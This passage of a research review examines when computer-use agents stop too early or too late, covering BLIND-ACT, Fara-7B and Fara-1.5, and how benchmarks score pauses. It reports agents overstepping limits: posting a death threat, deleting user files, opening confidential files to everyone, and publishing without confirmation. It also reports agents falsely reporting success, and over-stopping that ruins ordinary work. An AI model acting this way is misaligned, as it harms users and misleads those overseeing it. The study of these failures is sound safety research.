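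A small test on longer tasks is more reassuring. With ConflictGuard, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rose from 2% to 36% on 50 tasks where the conflict appeared only after several steps. The published averages imply that its success on 50 ordinary tasks fell from 50% to 48%, a difference of one task.

The threshold is essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it and pushed UI-TARS towards stopping on every instruction, its success rate on ordinary instructions fell from 76.8% to 29.2%. This is more direct evidence of a trade-off between stopping too early and too late than Chen and colleagues' comparison of different phone agents.

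Some of the answers the benchmark treats as correct are debatable. One instruction is to click the red Aqua Mail icon, although the icon is blue. Many users would want the agent to open Aqua Mail anyway, but the benchmark counts that as a failure.

### Tasks that an agent shouldn't carry through

Some requests can be carried out but would have consequences the user probably doesn't want. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, call the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context "blind goal-directedness". Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and runs in OSWorld's virtual machines.

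A language model judged whether each agent intended to do the undesirable thing and whether it fully carried it out. The table shows the averages for nine models.

| Pattern | Example | Intended it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting the contents of a file as a comment, although the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is unclear | Choosing one of two scripts by its name and running it, which deletes the user's files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
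| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| **All tasks** | | **80.8%** | **41.3%** |

Claude Opus 4 intended the undesirable action least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. Llama-3.2-11B intended it in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to limited ability. An agent that often fails or stops partway can look safe in a test that records only completed actions.

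The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 45 of 48 sampled runs (93.75%), all from one model, GPT-4.1. In the three disagreements about intentions, the judge had flagged a run that the reviewers cleared, so the 80.8% may be somewhat too high. It also doesn't estimate how often this behaviour occurs in everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

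On BLIND-ACT, instructions to consider the context and reflect before each step lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. But every task in BLIND-ACT calls for restraint, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't measure whether the same instructions would make agents abandon ordinary work, as Huang and colleagues' test does.

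Ending the run isn't always the best response to these tasks. An agent that has to choose between two scripts can read them first. In another task, the user wants to share an agenda that contains private notes, and the agent could remove the notes or ask about them.

### Pausing before a purchase or a message

Some agents stop deliberately so that the user can approve a step that is hard to undo. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small web agent that Microsoft trained to stop at "critical points", where the next step would use personal information in a transaction, communicate on the user's behalf, or do something difficult to reverse. The recommended instructions in *Fara 7B*, Microsoft's documentation for the model on Hugging Face, list checkout, booking, purchases, calls, emails and orders as examples.

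In the system that produced Fara-7B's training examples, one model operated the browser while a second supervised it. If the first model tried to stop before finishing the task or reaching a critical point, the software cancelled the stop. At a critical point, the software disabled every action except stopping, even if the task was unfinished. The model then had to explain why it couldn't continue, and Fara-7B learned from both the stops and the explanations.

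Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B on 23 tasks in replicas of popular websites. It stopped before the critical point in 19 of them. In two of the other four, it marked an email as read, which is easy to reverse. In the third, it liked a post, as the user had explicitly asked. In the fourth, it published a post without confirmation, which was more serious.

A pause is useful only if the agent can continue after approval. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* announcement includes a demonstration in which the agent buys a game controller and asks for approval at each critical point. But Awadallah and colleagues warn that the model may not behave as expected beyond these points, because they kept behaviour beyond them out of the training data.

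Its successor learned to take the final step once the user agrees. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies each task by whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. The agent asks for any missing details, and if it lacks permission, it fills in everything it can and asks before submitting. A request to book a particular hotel room doesn't count as permission to submit the booking, but adding "Submit when complete" to a request does.

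Fara-1.5 has separate actions for asking the user a question and for ending the run. Fara-7B has only the action for ending the run, so its log can show the same action whether it paused at a checkout or gave up.

Google's Gemini computer-use tool handles confirmation differently. Its documentation describes a safety system that can classify each action the model proposes as allowed, blocked or requiring the user's confirmation. The developer's software then has to ask the user or halt the run. According to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, when Google released the feature in June 2026, confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions was off unless developers switched it on. Two agents built on the same model may therefore behave differently at the same checkout.

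### How benchmarks score a pause

Microsoft's web benchmark, WebTailBench, originally penalized agents that stopped at a page asking for customer details, even if they could continue only by inventing a name and address. The version released with Fara-1.5 counts such a stop as a success when the agent can't legitimately finish without information the user hasn't given. No user is present during the test, so when Fara-1.5 asks a question, the software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without making anything up or crossing a critical point.

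In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give each run two scores. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the parts of the task well. The outcome score records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt loses process points for insufficient effort, as the agent that pressed Page Down once in VS Code presumably would.

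In one example, the user asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon. The scoring criteria require the agent to proceed "up to (but not beyond) the Critical Point", so it earns full credit for that part without buying anything. A benchmark that checked for a completed order would fail the same run.

Under Fara-1.5's rules, some of the early stops counted in other studies could be correct. In *iOSWorld*'s ride task, for example, the agent should pause before pressing the final "Request" button unless the user has already given permission to book the ride.

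Run-time checks can also treat a correct stop as premature. The judge in VLAA-GUI requires visible confirmation that a message was sent. If an agent prepares an email, stops for approval and has no way to end its turn except "done", the judge will reject the stop and push the agent towards clicking Send.

### A test for a proper stop

Whether an agent was right to stop early depends on whether the user had authorised the next required step, whether that step was possible, and whether the agent truthfully reported what was left undone.

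| | Truthful report | False report of success |
|---|---|---|
| **The step was authorised and possible** | Premature, but the user knows that work remains | Premature, and a false completion |
| **The step was unauthorised or impossible** | Proper stop | Right place to stop, but a false completion |

Authorisation is often the hardest part to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. An agent with mailbox access may be able to send any message even though the user asked only for a draft. The study also warns against constant interruptions and reports that time pressure and fatigue affect how closely people monitor an agent. If an agent asks about every click, its users may start approving requests without reading them.

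Whether a task is possible is easier to judge after the run than during it. An agent that stops after a thorough search and describes what it tried has behaved reasonably, even if it missed the option it needed. That stop still counts as premature because the task was feasible, but a training method might penalize it less than a stop after a single key press.

What an agent tells the user matters even when it stops in the right place. OpenCUA-7B stopped with an email ready and the Send button in view, and reported success. A user who read that report would think the email had gone out. If the agent had said the message was ready and asked whether to send it, stopping there could have been appropriate.

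In the Spotify run, the user had asked for help installing the program, so opening its entry and clicking Install were part of the request. Installing it is also easy to undo. The baseline could have taken both steps, so it stopped prematurely, and its report was false.

If the user had asked only whether Spotify was in the store, the agent would have been right to stop at the search results. If the program had cost money, the agent should have asked before buying it, unless the user had already approved the price. If Spotify had been missing from the store, the agent should have tried another reasonable source or reported that it couldn't find the program.

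Pausing is more likely to be right at the password prompt after the Install click. If the user had supplied the password for this purpose, the agent should have entered it and continued. Otherwise it should have asked for the password and explained that Spotify wasn't installed yet.
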